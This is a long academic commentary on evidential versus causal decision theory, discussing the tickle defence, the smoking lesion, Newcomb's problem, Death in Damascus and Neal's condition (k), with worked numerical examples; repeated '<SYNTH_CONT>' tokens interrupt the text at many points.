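Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suspects that the tickle defence is an afterthought. Nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke, and Neal doubts that a tickle is the reason. They may simply see that smoking does no harm. Neal may well be right about people's intuitions, but the defence doesn't need to explain them. It only needs to show that EDT doesn't give the absurd advice not to smoke. If it succeeds, though, the smoking lesion no longer helps anyone choose between EDT and CDT. Neal notes that Ahmed himself says an agent who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion problem.

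### Beliefs and desires as the tickle

In many problems, the agent has no craving to use as evidence. Eells argued that a rational agent always knows its own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge, called a metatickle, serves as the same kind of evidence. He again relies on the premise that only beliefs, desires and deliberation move a rational agent, so a hidden cause can influence its choice only through them.

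Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, and S the fact the agent cares about, such as getting cancer. If C affects the act only through T, then

P(a | T and C) = P(a | T and not C)

Because independence runs in both directions, this gives

P(C | a and T) = P(C | T)

and therefore

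P(S | a and T) = P(S | T)

The last step also requires that nothing except C connects the act with S. If the agent knows T, its act gives it no further evidence about S.

In Newcomb's problem, S is the presence of the million. Something about the agent must have led both to the prediction and to the choice, or the predictor could not be so reliable. On Eells's assumption, that something works through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows them gives the million the same probability p whichever act it considers, so

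V(one box) = 1,000,000p

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

EDT then recommends taking both boxes, whatever p is. Eells welcomed this result, since he wanted EDT to agree with CDT. But it gives anyone who prefers EDT because it recommends one box a reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. On his account, the agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. Taking one box is evidence of the million at the start, but by the end the agent knows its own preferences so well that performing the act gives it almost no new information.

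Ahmed suggests that an agent who doesn't know how much it wants to smoke can find out by deliberating, since it becomes confident that it will smoke and infers that it has the desire. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* objects that if the agent becomes certain that it will smoke, abstaining has probability zero and EDT's formula doesn't assign it a value. If the agent is only fairly confident, learning that it will smoke is still bad news. Being confident that it will smoke therefore can't replace knowing how much it wants to.

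### Lewis's objection

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may face a Newcomb problem because something besides its beliefs and desires affects its choices, or because it can't tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are.

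Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory is demanding to use. CDT requires probabilities for hypotheses about how everything relevant depends on the agent's acts, and few real people could supply them. On this view, if we are comparing the two theories as guides, we should compare the best version of each. Huttegger adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious, because people can have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs.

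This reply is reasonable if the question is how far ideal versions of EDT and CDT agree, but it doesn't show that EDT itself requires self-knowledge. An agent could always choose the act with the highest V, relative to its actual beliefs and desires, without knowing what they are. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* makes this point against Ahmed, and adds that the axioms underlying Jeffrey's theory don't imply self-knowledge. An evaluator who puts T into K is therefore adding a fact about the agent to the specification. For agents who lack introspection, EDT's formula is the same, applied to whatever they do know.

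### Skyrms's objection

The philosopher Brian Skyrms granted much of what Eells assumed about self-knowledge, but he objected that Eells and Jeffrey had described the end of deliberation without showing how an agent would get there. He modelled the process by which an agent deliberates.

In Skyrms's model, the agent has a probability x of taking both boxes, which rises while V(both boxes) is higher than V(one box) and falls while it is lower. If the link between the act and the million never weakened, deliberation would lead almost every agent to take one box. To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that the link weakens as the agent becomes surer of what it will do, so that the gap between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

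The two acts have equal value when the gap is 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 80 percentage points when x is a half, the acts have equal value at x ≈ 0.0003 and x ≈ 0.9997. These figures are invented, but other smooth curves of this shape behave similarly.

Between those two points, taking one box has the higher value, so x falls. If x drops below 0.0003, the gap becomes so small that taking both boxes has the higher value, and x rises again. The agent therefore settles at about 0.0003, almost certain that it will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts out more than 99.97% sure that it will.

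So an agent can know a lot about itself and still fail to reach CDT's verdict. Eells responded with a model in which the agent also feels an urgency to decide, which is supposed to push it out of indecision and towards taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that an agent's haste or patience is not part of its preferences over outcomes, so the result is a new theory rather than a defence of EDT.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

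Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for x but drops the assumption that the link weakens only as the agent becomes sure of its choice. An agent could learn all about its own attitudes and still be undecided. In the new model, P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) are separate quantities that move towards each other as long as they differ and stay equal once they are equal.

Suppose the two probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1. Taking one box is then worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000, so the agent at first leans towards one box. As it learns more about its own inclinations, the probabilities converge. When they reach 0.5004 and 0.4996, taking one box is worth 500,400 and taking both is worth 500,600, so the agent starts to lean towards both boxes.

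In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops when the acts have equal value. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there if its act is still evidence about the million, because further thought might reveal more. The stopping point is also fragile, since any further weakening of the link between the act and the million would make taking both boxes better.

The model makes EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem only if deliberation removes all or nearly all of the link. Huttegger doesn't claim that it always will. An agent may believe that the predictor knows things about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by thinking, and this belief isn't obviously irrational. Huttegger says such an agent lacks "integrity", meaning that it doesn't see its choice as resulting purely from its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts.

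Given the usual prizes, the condition is hard to meet. Even if self-knowledge reduces the gap from 80 percentage points to 1, taking one box is still better by 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. So EDT still recommends one box even if the agent suspects the predictor of only a little extra insight. Huttegger regards a lack of integrity as an uncomfortable position, since the agent believes that something outside its reasons influences its choice. This may be so, but a person who was told about a very successful predictor would have good grounds for that belief.

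### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by a thousand dollars whether or not the million is there, so an evaluator need not ask how the two conditional probabilities become equal. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem where the way they become equal does matter.

Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. Death is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1, so the utilities are:

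| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Tereza is 99% confident that Death will predict her choice, staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. EDT recommends staying, because she will probably die either way and staying saves the fare. CDT has trouble giving a stable answer, because as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Some versions of CDT that model deliberation recommend using a chance device that makes her flee with a probability slightly below one half.

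Now let Tereza take her own beliefs and desires into account. Write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and f for the probability that he is in Aleppo if she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

so staying is better when s + f is above 0.9 and fleeing is better when it is below. Self-knowledge makes s and f equal, but it doesn't determine the value at which they meet. If s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99, they could meet in several places:

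| s and f meet at | V(stay) | V(flee) | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Fleeing |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Staying |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Staying |

Khan thinks the midpoint is the most plausible, because both initial probabilities reflect Death's skill and Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. But if s and f move towards each other at the same speed, their sum never changes, so the act that looked better at the beginning still looks better at the end. An agent that started with s = 0.01 and f = 0.8 would flee, however long it deliberated this way.

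EDT would match the versions of CDT that recommend a chance device only if s and f met at exactly 0.45, just as Tereza's probability of fleeing reached the recommended figure. Khan considers this contrived. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, EDT prefers one box only if P(million | one box) exceeds P(million | both boxes) by more than 0.001. Once the two probabilities are equal, the agent takes both boxes, however they became equal. The value at which they meet affects only how much money the agent expects to find.

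### The popcorn problem

Sobel had already argued in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that removing the correlation isn't always enough to reach CDT's verdict. In his example, you are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you have decided not to go and look because you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that when there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes a signal too fast for you to notice. You are so suggestible that if you changed your mind and went, it would probably be because the signal had influenced you. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn.

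Sobel gives no exact figures, so suppose that finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −2, and staying put when there is none 0. Suppose also that the probability of popcorn is 95% if you go and 2% if you stay. At the start, going is worth 9 and staying is worth −0.04, so EDT recommends going. As you calculate this, you become more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Once your act gives you no further evidence about the popcorn, you are 95% sure it is there whether you go or stay, and EDT still recommends going. Yet before you began to calculate, you had good reason to think the vendor had sold out, and nothing has happened since except your own thinking. Sobel thinks you should plainly stay in your seat, as CDT recommends.

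*Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) also argues that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems where neither act is better in every state.

The objection succeeds against the claim that removing the correlation always makes EDT agree with CDT. It is less clear that EDT must recommend going to the lobby. You became more confident that you would go because of a calculation, which you would have done even if the screen had flashed nothing. If you realise this, your inclination to go is not evidence of a signal, and the probability of popcorn should stay at about 4%, as it was when you were 98% sure of staying. Going is then worth about −9.2 and staying about −0.1. As in Death in Damascus, the verdict depends on the value at which the conditional probabilities meet, which depends on what you think explains your inclination.

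### The population argument

Some defenders of EDT argue, without relying on an urge, that it recommends smoking. They start from the point that if everyone followed EDT's supposed advice to abstain, smoking would have no link with the lesion. They then extend this to a country where only some people follow EDT. The smokers there follow some other rule or none, so the correlation can't come from EDT agents. An EDT agent therefore has no reason to apply the correlation to itself, and EDT recommends smoking.

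Ahmed gives a related argument about a single agent. Suppose that EDT recommends abstaining, and that the agent knows both that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that if it abstains, it will do so for that reason. If it then abstains, it learns that it tends to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the lesion, so the probability of the lesion doesn't change. By the same averaging as in Vassend's computer example, smoking must also leave that probability unchanged, provided that both acts are possible. Smoking is then no worse as news about cancer than abstaining, which contradicts what we assumed the agent knows.

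Both arguments have trouble with an agent that is certain it will follow EDT and certain that EDT recommends abstaining. For this agent, smoking has probability zero, so P(lesion | smoke) is undefined. To give it a value, the evaluator has to imagine how such an agent could come to smoke:

- It might smoke through a random slip that has nothing to do with the lesion. Smoking would then be no evidence of cancer, and EDT would recommend it.
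- The lesion might occasionally take over. If this happens to 1% of the people who have the lesion, and nobody else ever smokes, then smoking proves that the agent has it. The values are 10 − 90 = −80 for smoking and about −25.9 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining.

With a takeover, the correlation does come from EDT agents, though it is doubtful whether being taken over is something an agent can choose.

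*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* constructs a case in which the correlation arises through rational choice alone. The gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a mild desire, and nobody can tell by introspection how strong their own desire is. The commentary's author isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent.

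The arithmetic does at least seem to work. Let smoking be worth 120 to people with the lesion and 10 to everyone else, let cancer be worth −100, and suppose everyone acts as EDT recommends given the desires they actually have. If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, the risk of cancer is 90% for smokers and 10% for abstainers. For people with the lesion, smoking is worth 120 − 90 = 30 and abstaining is worth −10, so they smoke. For the others, smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining is worth −10, so they abstain. Everyone in this population follows EDT, and smoking is perfectly correlated with the lesion.

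The correlation disappears if people can tell how much they want to smoke. Anyone with a mild desire can then infer that they don't have the lesion and that their risk is 10% whether or not they smoke, so they smoke. People with the lesion smoke too, so everyone does. The population argument therefore needs the tickle defence's assumption about self-knowledge in a case like this.

### Whether the lesion could promote a decision rule

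The lesion might affect how people decide rather than what they want. If it made people more likely to follow CDT, those with the lesion would smoke more often even if everyone had the same urge and beliefs.

Ahmed calls this absurd. In any realistic version of the story, the lesion makes people smoke whether or not they have ever heard of it. People who have never heard that smoking is a sign of the lesion have no reason to abstain because of it, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to them. A lesion that only made people favour one theory over the other would not affect whether these people smoke. The lesion must therefore cause smoking in some other way, and Ahmed thinks it does so by influencing people's desires and beliefs.

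Eells rejected the possibility for a different reason. He thought that an agent's rationality already settles which decision rule it uses, so a common cause can't change the rule. He also thought that whatever made the agent rational, such as its training and genes, would overwhelm any influence from the common cause.

Neal answers both. Ahmed assumes that some people don't know about the correlation, but we can stipulate that everyone does. In Neal's story, everyone used to believe, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others didn't. Later research found that smoking and cancer really were correlated, and a randomized trial showed that smoking did no harm. Interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and abstainers. The remaining explanation is that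 a common cause affects both the risk of cancer and the rule people use to decide.

Neal replies to Eells that people can try to be rational and still make mistakes about decision theory. Careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be mistaken, whichever side is right. Someone with the lesion may follow CDT and someone without it may follow EDT, each considering their own choice rational.

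In this story, the agent gets no advance warning from an urge, so Neal concludes that EDT seems to recommend abstaining. He still thinks the agent should smoke. He suggests that if you noticed that people you considered rational got cancer more often, you would hardly expect to protect yourself by doing something you considered irrational.

Neal's story shows that Ahmed and Eells were too quick to rule out this kind of lesion. But whether EDT recommends abstaining depends on whether the agent already knows its own decision rule. Suppose 80% of people with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, 20% of people without it do the same, and everyone else follows EDT and has so far abstained. These proportions reproduce the original table. An agent that doesn't know which rule it will follow can learn about the lesion from its act, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −14.7.

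An agent that already knows it follows EDT has a 14.7% risk of cancer, because only 5.9% of the people who follow EDT have the lesion. If it thinks that any departure from this group's usual behaviour would have nothing to do with the lesion, its risk is the same whether it smokes or not. Smoking is then worth −4.7 and abstaining −14.7, so EDT recommends smoking. Knowing its own rule stops the agent's choice from being evidence about the lesion, as feeling the urge does in the ordinary tickle defence. If every follower of EDT reasoned in this way, they would all smoke, and the correlation would disappear. Neal's case therefore works only if agents are unsure of their own rule until they act, as someone still weighing up the arguments for EDT and CDT might be.

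## Newcomb's problem for an agent who knows a lot about itself

The usual calculation for Newcomb's problem treats the predictor's success rate with other people as the agent's own probability that the prediction is correct. But the agent knows many facts about itself that the success rate doesn't reflect. So the argument that EDT recommends taking one box must also assume that the agent's choice is still strong enough evidence of the prediction after the agent takes these facts into account.

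### The 1.001 rule

Let r₁ be the agent's probability, given K, that the prediction is correct if it takes one box. Let r₂ be the same probability if it takes both. An agent that takes one box finds the million when the prediction is correct, and an agent that takes both finds it when the prediction is wrong, so

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × r₁

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − r₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

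V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × (r₁ + r₂ − 1.001)

EDT recommends one box when r₁ and r₂ add up to more than 1.001. If they are equal, each must exceed 0.5005. In general, the sum must exceed 1 plus the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so putting $100,000 in the transparent box would raise the threshold to 1.1.

If the sum is exactly 1, the million is equally likely whichever choice the agent makes. Eells's metatickle argument leads to that sum, and so to taking both boxes.

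The predictor's overall success rate doesn't determine the sum. Suppose 950 people out of 1,000 take both boxes, and the predictor expects everyone to do so. It is right 95% of the time, but r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal recounts that Robert Stalnaker at first thought a 90% success rate would arise this way, because he expected almost everyone to take both.

Levi (1975) argued in *Newcomb's many problems* that the problem is underspecified. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to describe the predictor's overall success rate. That rate doesn't determine how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and how often about people who take both. EDT needs those two figures, so its recommendation is indeterminate.

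Neal answers that we should require the predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of people. This is a sensible reading of the story, since a predictor that expects the same choice from everyone shows no skill. But adding this requirement means accepting part of Levi's point, because "highly accurate" doesn't imply it.

### Condition (k)

Neal lists the conditions that a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. The one he labels (k) supplies the missing premise: during deliberation, nothing the agent knows should change its probability that the prediction is correct, given its choice. In symbols,

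P(correct | one box and B) = P(correct | both boxes and B) = R

Here R is the predictor's stated accuracy, and B is everything the agent knows that could bear on the matter. B might include that the agent lives in Paris, has a headache, or feels initially inclined to take one box. K plays this role in EDT's formula. Ahmed assumes something similar when he says that people facing Newcomb's problem have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who faces it.

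Condition (k) concerns the agent's beliefs about itself, which Eells distinguished from its beliefs about a random person. If (k) holds and R is above 0.5005, EDT recommends taking one box. But (k) isn't necessary for this verdict. Even if the agent's private knowledge pushes r₁ and r₂ well away from R, EDT still recommends one box as long as r₁ and r₂ add up to more than 1.001.

Whether the condition holds depends on how the predictor works. Neal describes one that needs no future technology. It sorts people into groups using facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are. To find out how each group chooses, it has a sample of people play what they believe is the real game, while bribed witnesses vouch for its record of past predictions.

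A predictor may need to be adjusted to be equally accurate for both choices. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the more common choice in each group is correct for 73.3% of the people who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both. If it also predicts one box for a random 13.9% of the larger group, it is correct for 77% of the people who make each choice.

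A simpler invented example is enough to show how the agent's knowledge matters. A thousand people belong to two equal groups:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 | 150 | One box |
| Group B | 150 | 350 | Both boxes |

The predictor is right about 350 of the 500 people who take one box and 350 of the 500 who take both, so its accuracy is 0.7 for either choice.

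### An agent that knows how the predictor treats its group

Suppose the agent knows that it belongs to group A and that the predictor always predicts one box for that group. The agent can then infer that the million is there. The prediction will be correct if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0. In group B, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. If the predictor instead used a chance device that made it predict one box for 60% of the group, r₁ would be 0.6 and r₂ would be 0.4. Since r₁ and r₂ always add up to 1, EDT recommends taking both boxes by a margin of $1,000, even though the predictor's accuracy across the population is still 0.7.

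Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story in which this happens, apparently without intending it. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants on a game show. One, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins a million dollars, while the other contestant's classmates scoff at her for leaving a thousand behind. The other is a graduate student in philosophy. The host asks whether Cassandra asked her about that, and she says it was the only question. She takes both boxes, finds the closed one empty and leaves with a thousand dollars, muttering that she would otherwise have got nothing.

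Neal argues that the student doesn't face a Newcomb problem, although the story seems to make fun of people who take both boxes. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on. So she can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty, much as if both boxes were transparent. If she is 99% sure of this whatever she does, the expected value is 10,000 for taking only the closed box and 11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking both, as she did.

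Viger and colleagues use the story to introduce an argument for taking one box. They argue that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, so the same psychological make-up influences both the prediction and the choice. They compare this to a golf swing, where the follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who intends to leave it out will hit the ball badly. The comparison might suit an oracle who had studied how the student reasons, but not one who asked only whether she was a philosophy student, because she would have given the same answer whichever choice she was going to make.

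### An agent that doesn't know its group

Suppose the agent knows every number in the table but not which group it belongs to, and initially considers both groups equally likely. This would be plausible if the groups depended on brain volume or a gene variant, but odd if they depended on age or birthplace. If the agent takes one box, the probability that it belongs to group A rises to 350/500, or 0.7, and so does the probability that the predictor expected one box. By the same reasoning, r₂ is 0.7. Taking one box has an expected value of $700,000 and taking both has an expected value of $301,000, so EDT favors one box by $399,000.

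The stated accuracy also holds if the agent doesn't know how common the groups are, how their members choose or how the predictor treats them. Each set of figures compatible with that accuracy would give a probability of 0.7. Neal points out that an agent unsure which set is correct should therefore also arrive at 0.7.

### An agent that is unsure how its group chooses

People usually know many of the groups they belong to, but not how the members of those groups choose in Newcomb's problem. Neal uses this to repair the game-show story. In the repaired version, the student has only just started her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and hasn't heard what philosophy students think about the boxes. If she sees herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what Cassandra predicted.

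The table can also illustrate this if the agent knows that it belongs to group A, but not whether A mostly takes one box or mostly takes both. If the agent considers these equally likely, its choice makes it 70% likely that A mostly chooses the same way, and the stated accuracy still holds.

If the agent starts out 90% confident that its group mostly takes one box, Bayes' rule gives

r₁ = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.955

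r₂ = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.206

Condition (k) fails badly, because the agent thinks the million is probably there even if it takes both boxes. But the sum is about 1.16, so EDT still recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff about $159,000 higher. For EDT to recommend both boxes, the agent would have to be more than about 99.95% sure which way its group leans.

Neal ran simulations with a wider range of beliefs. In the simplest ones, the agent knows the sizes of two groups, which group it belongs to, and that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7. It starts with a probability distribution over the share of people in each group who take one box. It then rules out combinations of shares that are incompatible with an accuracy of 0.7, and updates on its own choice. Some of Neal's results appear below, with the margins that follow from the 1.001 rule.

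| Size of the agent's group | What the agent initially believes about the groups | r₁ | r₂ | EDT's margin for one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any share of one-boxers is equally likely in either | 0.700 | 0.700 | $399,000 |
| 80% | The same | 0.717 | 0.717 | $433,000 |
| 20% | The same | 0.631 | 0.631 | $261,000 |
| 20% | Both lean slightly towards taking both boxes | 0.684 | 0.550 | $233,000 |
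| 20% | On average, 40% take one box in its own group and 28% in the other | 0.769 | 0.287 | $55,000 |

If the groups are the same size and the agent has the same beliefs about each, knowing which group it belongs to doesn't help it, and Neal proves that the probabilities stay at exactly 0.7. They move away from 0.7 when the agent belongs to a small group or already has a view about how that group's members choose.

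The 0.287 in the last row looks strange because it means the predictor is probably wrong about this agent if it takes both boxes. Another of Neal's examples, in which 40% of a small group take one box and nobody outside the group does, suggests why. To be equally accurate about both choices, the predictor may have to predict one box for nearly everyone in the group, although most of them take both. The agent in the last row has a similar reason to think the predictor expected it to take one box. It considers the million 76.9% likely if it takes one box and 71.3% likely if it takes both.

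With the usual prizes, that difference is large enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. If the transparent box held $100,000, however, taking one box would be worth $769,000 to this agent and taking both would be worth $813,000, so EDT would recommend taking both. An evaluator who used the stated accuracy of 0.7 would calculate $700,000 for one box and $400,000 for both, and would wrongly report that EDT recommends taking one.

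### Private knowledge

Even if the predictor keeps its groups secret, the agent knows things about itself that the predictor doesn't. In section 4.4 of his paper, Neal models this by adding a second set of groups that only the agent considers. The agent's private group might be people who have read Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem and got a headache while thinking about what to do.

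The effect depends on how unusual the agent believes itself to be. In one simulation, the predictor's two groups are the same size, and the agent has a private trait that only 20% of people have. Its probability that the prediction is correct falls from 0.7 to about 0.56, whichever choice it makes, because the predictor's record mostly reflects people without the trait and the agent can't be sure that people with it choose in the same way. For someone without the trait, the probability rises to about 0.73. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, since the expected payoff is higher by about $123,000 for the agent with the trait and $468,000 for the one without.

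If the agent doesn't know whether its version of a trait is rare, its probability returns to the original 0.7. Suppose that 60% of people have one version and 40% have the other, and the agent knows which version it has but not which is more common. Neal's simulation gives a probability of 0.725 for an agent with the common version and 0.662 for one with the rare version. Having a version is evidence that it is common, so the agent should be 60% confident that it has the common one. Its overall probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.725 + 0.4 × 0.662, or about 0.7.

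A real person has far more private knowledge than any such model can include, and some of it arises during deliberation. You might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual, and doubt that the predictor allowed for it. Neal suggests that the predictor could reduce such doubts by concealing its groups or making them so narrow that the "unusual" trait is common within them. He accepts that this may not always work, but for his purposes it is enough that we can easily imagine a case in which condition (k) holds.

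The 1.001 rule shows how strong such doubts would have to be. Suppose the agent gives probability v to the hypothesis that some peculiarity makes its choice independent of the prediction, and otherwise accepts the accuracy of 0.7. If its choice is no evidence for or against this hypothesis, r₁ + r₂ is 1 + 0.4 × (1 − v). EDT then recommends both boxes only if v is above 99.75%, which is more confidence than vague feelings of being special would give the agent.

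Knowing one's own plan can change the verdict of evidential decision theory. In another of Neal's examples, everyone chooses with a chance device whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. Half of the people set it to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which half a person belongs to, and predicts one box for the first half and both boxes for the second. It is therefore right about 80% of those who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But an agent that knows it has settled on 0.8 can infer that the million is there. The prediction is then certain to be right if the agent takes one box (r₁ = 1) and wrong if it takes both (r₂ = 0), so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

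### What people believe when they choose

Experiments on Newcomb's problem rarely establish whether the participants accept this premise. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky describe the best-known one in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their 40 subjects had just answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. Shafir and Tversky told them that a program had used these answers to predict each subject's next choice. The subjects could take either a closed box that might hold 250 points or both that box and another holding 20 points. They were also told that 92% of the people who took only the closed box had found the points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Neal reports that 65% of the subjects took only the closed box.

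A subject who applied these figures to themselves would have valued one box at 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and both boxes at 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5, so EDT would have recommended one box. But the experiment doesn't show whether the subjects did so. Ahmed suggests that they thought the program detected the causes of their initial inclinations. Since they knew those inclinations, EDT would then have recommended both boxes. Neal agrees that EDT would recommend both boxes to subjects who believed this, but sees little reason to think that they did.

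Neal also points out that the program didn't exist, that the stakes were about a dollar, and that the subjects had little time to think. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others. The experiment doesn't show how many of the subjects were following EDT, because someone following EDT could have made either choice, depending on whether they thought the program's claimed record applied to them.

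Later results suggest that small changes to the story greatly affect people's choices. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online studies in which participants could take or refuse a thousand dollars. A predictor had already paid a million into their account if it expected them to refuse. In one study, 84.8% refused the thousand, the equivalent of taking one box. In the other, participants were told that the predictor was a machine using information it had collected before the show, and were asked about all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the prediction was correct. There, 66.3% took the thousand. The studies also recruited people through different websites, and each excluded about 71% of its participants for failing checks, so it is hard to say which change caused the different results.

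The second study also asked participants which choice they would prefer to learn they had made if they woke up the next day and couldn't remember. Of the 61 who took the thousand, 56 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. The machine had never made a mistake in two million predictions, so anyone who applied that record to themselves should have thought that refusing was much better news. Perhaps many of them didn't apply it, though they may only have wanted to be consistent with their previous answer.

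### Whether the agent's ignorance should matter

Shafir and Tversky have their own explanation for why people take one box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many of their subjects competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. *Thinking through uncertainty* describes this as violating the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option whatever you learned about the state of the world, you should prefer it before you learn anything.

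EDT shows the same pattern in the example with two groups. If the agent knows whether it is in group A or group B, EDT recommends taking both boxes, whichever group it is. If the agent doesn't know its group, EDT recommends taking one box.

Neal, who defends CDT, considers this a mistake. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, food, reading and perhaps their approach to Newcomb's problem, so the predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. He argues that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the prediction, you should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which one is real.

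Ahmed has replied to an argument of this kind that the agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box before it gets the information, but not afterwards. These are different decision problems, so different acts can be rational in them. It would beg the question against EDT to assume that the change doesn't matter because the act's effects are the same. This reply clears EDT of inconsistency, but it gives no reason to give up the sure-thing principle to someone who already accepts it in such cases.

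Neal also tries to weaken the intuition that one-boxers must be doing something right because they get rich. In his impersonal version of the problem, the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a population, according to what most of them would do. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, and you consider the two possibilities equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, your choice is 80% likely to match the majority's. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of 800,000, and taking both has an expected value of 201,000. Condition (k) holds with R = 0.8, although the predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other.

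Either everyone in the population has a million dollars in the closed box or nobody does, so people who take both boxes always leave with a thousand dollars more than those who take one. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't cite their wealth as an argument. That is true within a single population. But suppose there are many populations of the same size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, and only the first half have the million. The average one-boxer then leaves with $800,000 and the average two-boxer with $201,000. A defender of CDT will compare one-boxers and two-boxers whose closed boxes had the same contents, while a defender of EDT will compare all one-boxers with all two-boxers.

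## Agents who cannot see what drives their choices

An agent that notices its urge to smoke can add the urge to K, as the tickle defence requires. But it may be unable to add other influences on its choice, however carefully it reflects. Its act is then evidence about those influences, and critics say EDT goes wrong by taking that evidence into account.

### A conjecture about hidden inputs

In the post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski reports a conjecture that EDT and CDT would give the same advice to an agent that could condition on every input to its decision. On this view, real agents often can't do this, so EDT misleads them, and CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the missing inputs would have screened off. Demski half-remembered the idea from an academic paper and considered it at least plausible.

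The claim about ideal agents is the easiest to defend. An act can be evidence about its effects. It can also be evidence about its causes, and about anything else those causes influence. If K already includes all the direct causes of the act, the agent has nothing more to learn about them from acting, so

P(o | a and K) = P(o | do(a) and K)

An intervention gives the same result because it cuts the act off from its causes. The equation assumes that every link between act and outcome runs through the act's causes or its effects, and that each act still has positive probability once the agent knows the inputs.

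Knowing every input is a demanding condition. In an objection to Eells's defence of EDT, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich argues that an agent may know that its beliefs and desires produce its choice without knowing how. If it doubts that it chooses by maximising expected utility, its choice in Newcomb's problem may still be evidence about the prediction. Some inputs may also come after the choice. According to *Impartiality and causal decision theory*, Eells's defence allows that a choice may fail to determine the act perfectly. If whatever causes such slips is linked to the outcome, knowing one's beliefs and desires won't screen off that link.

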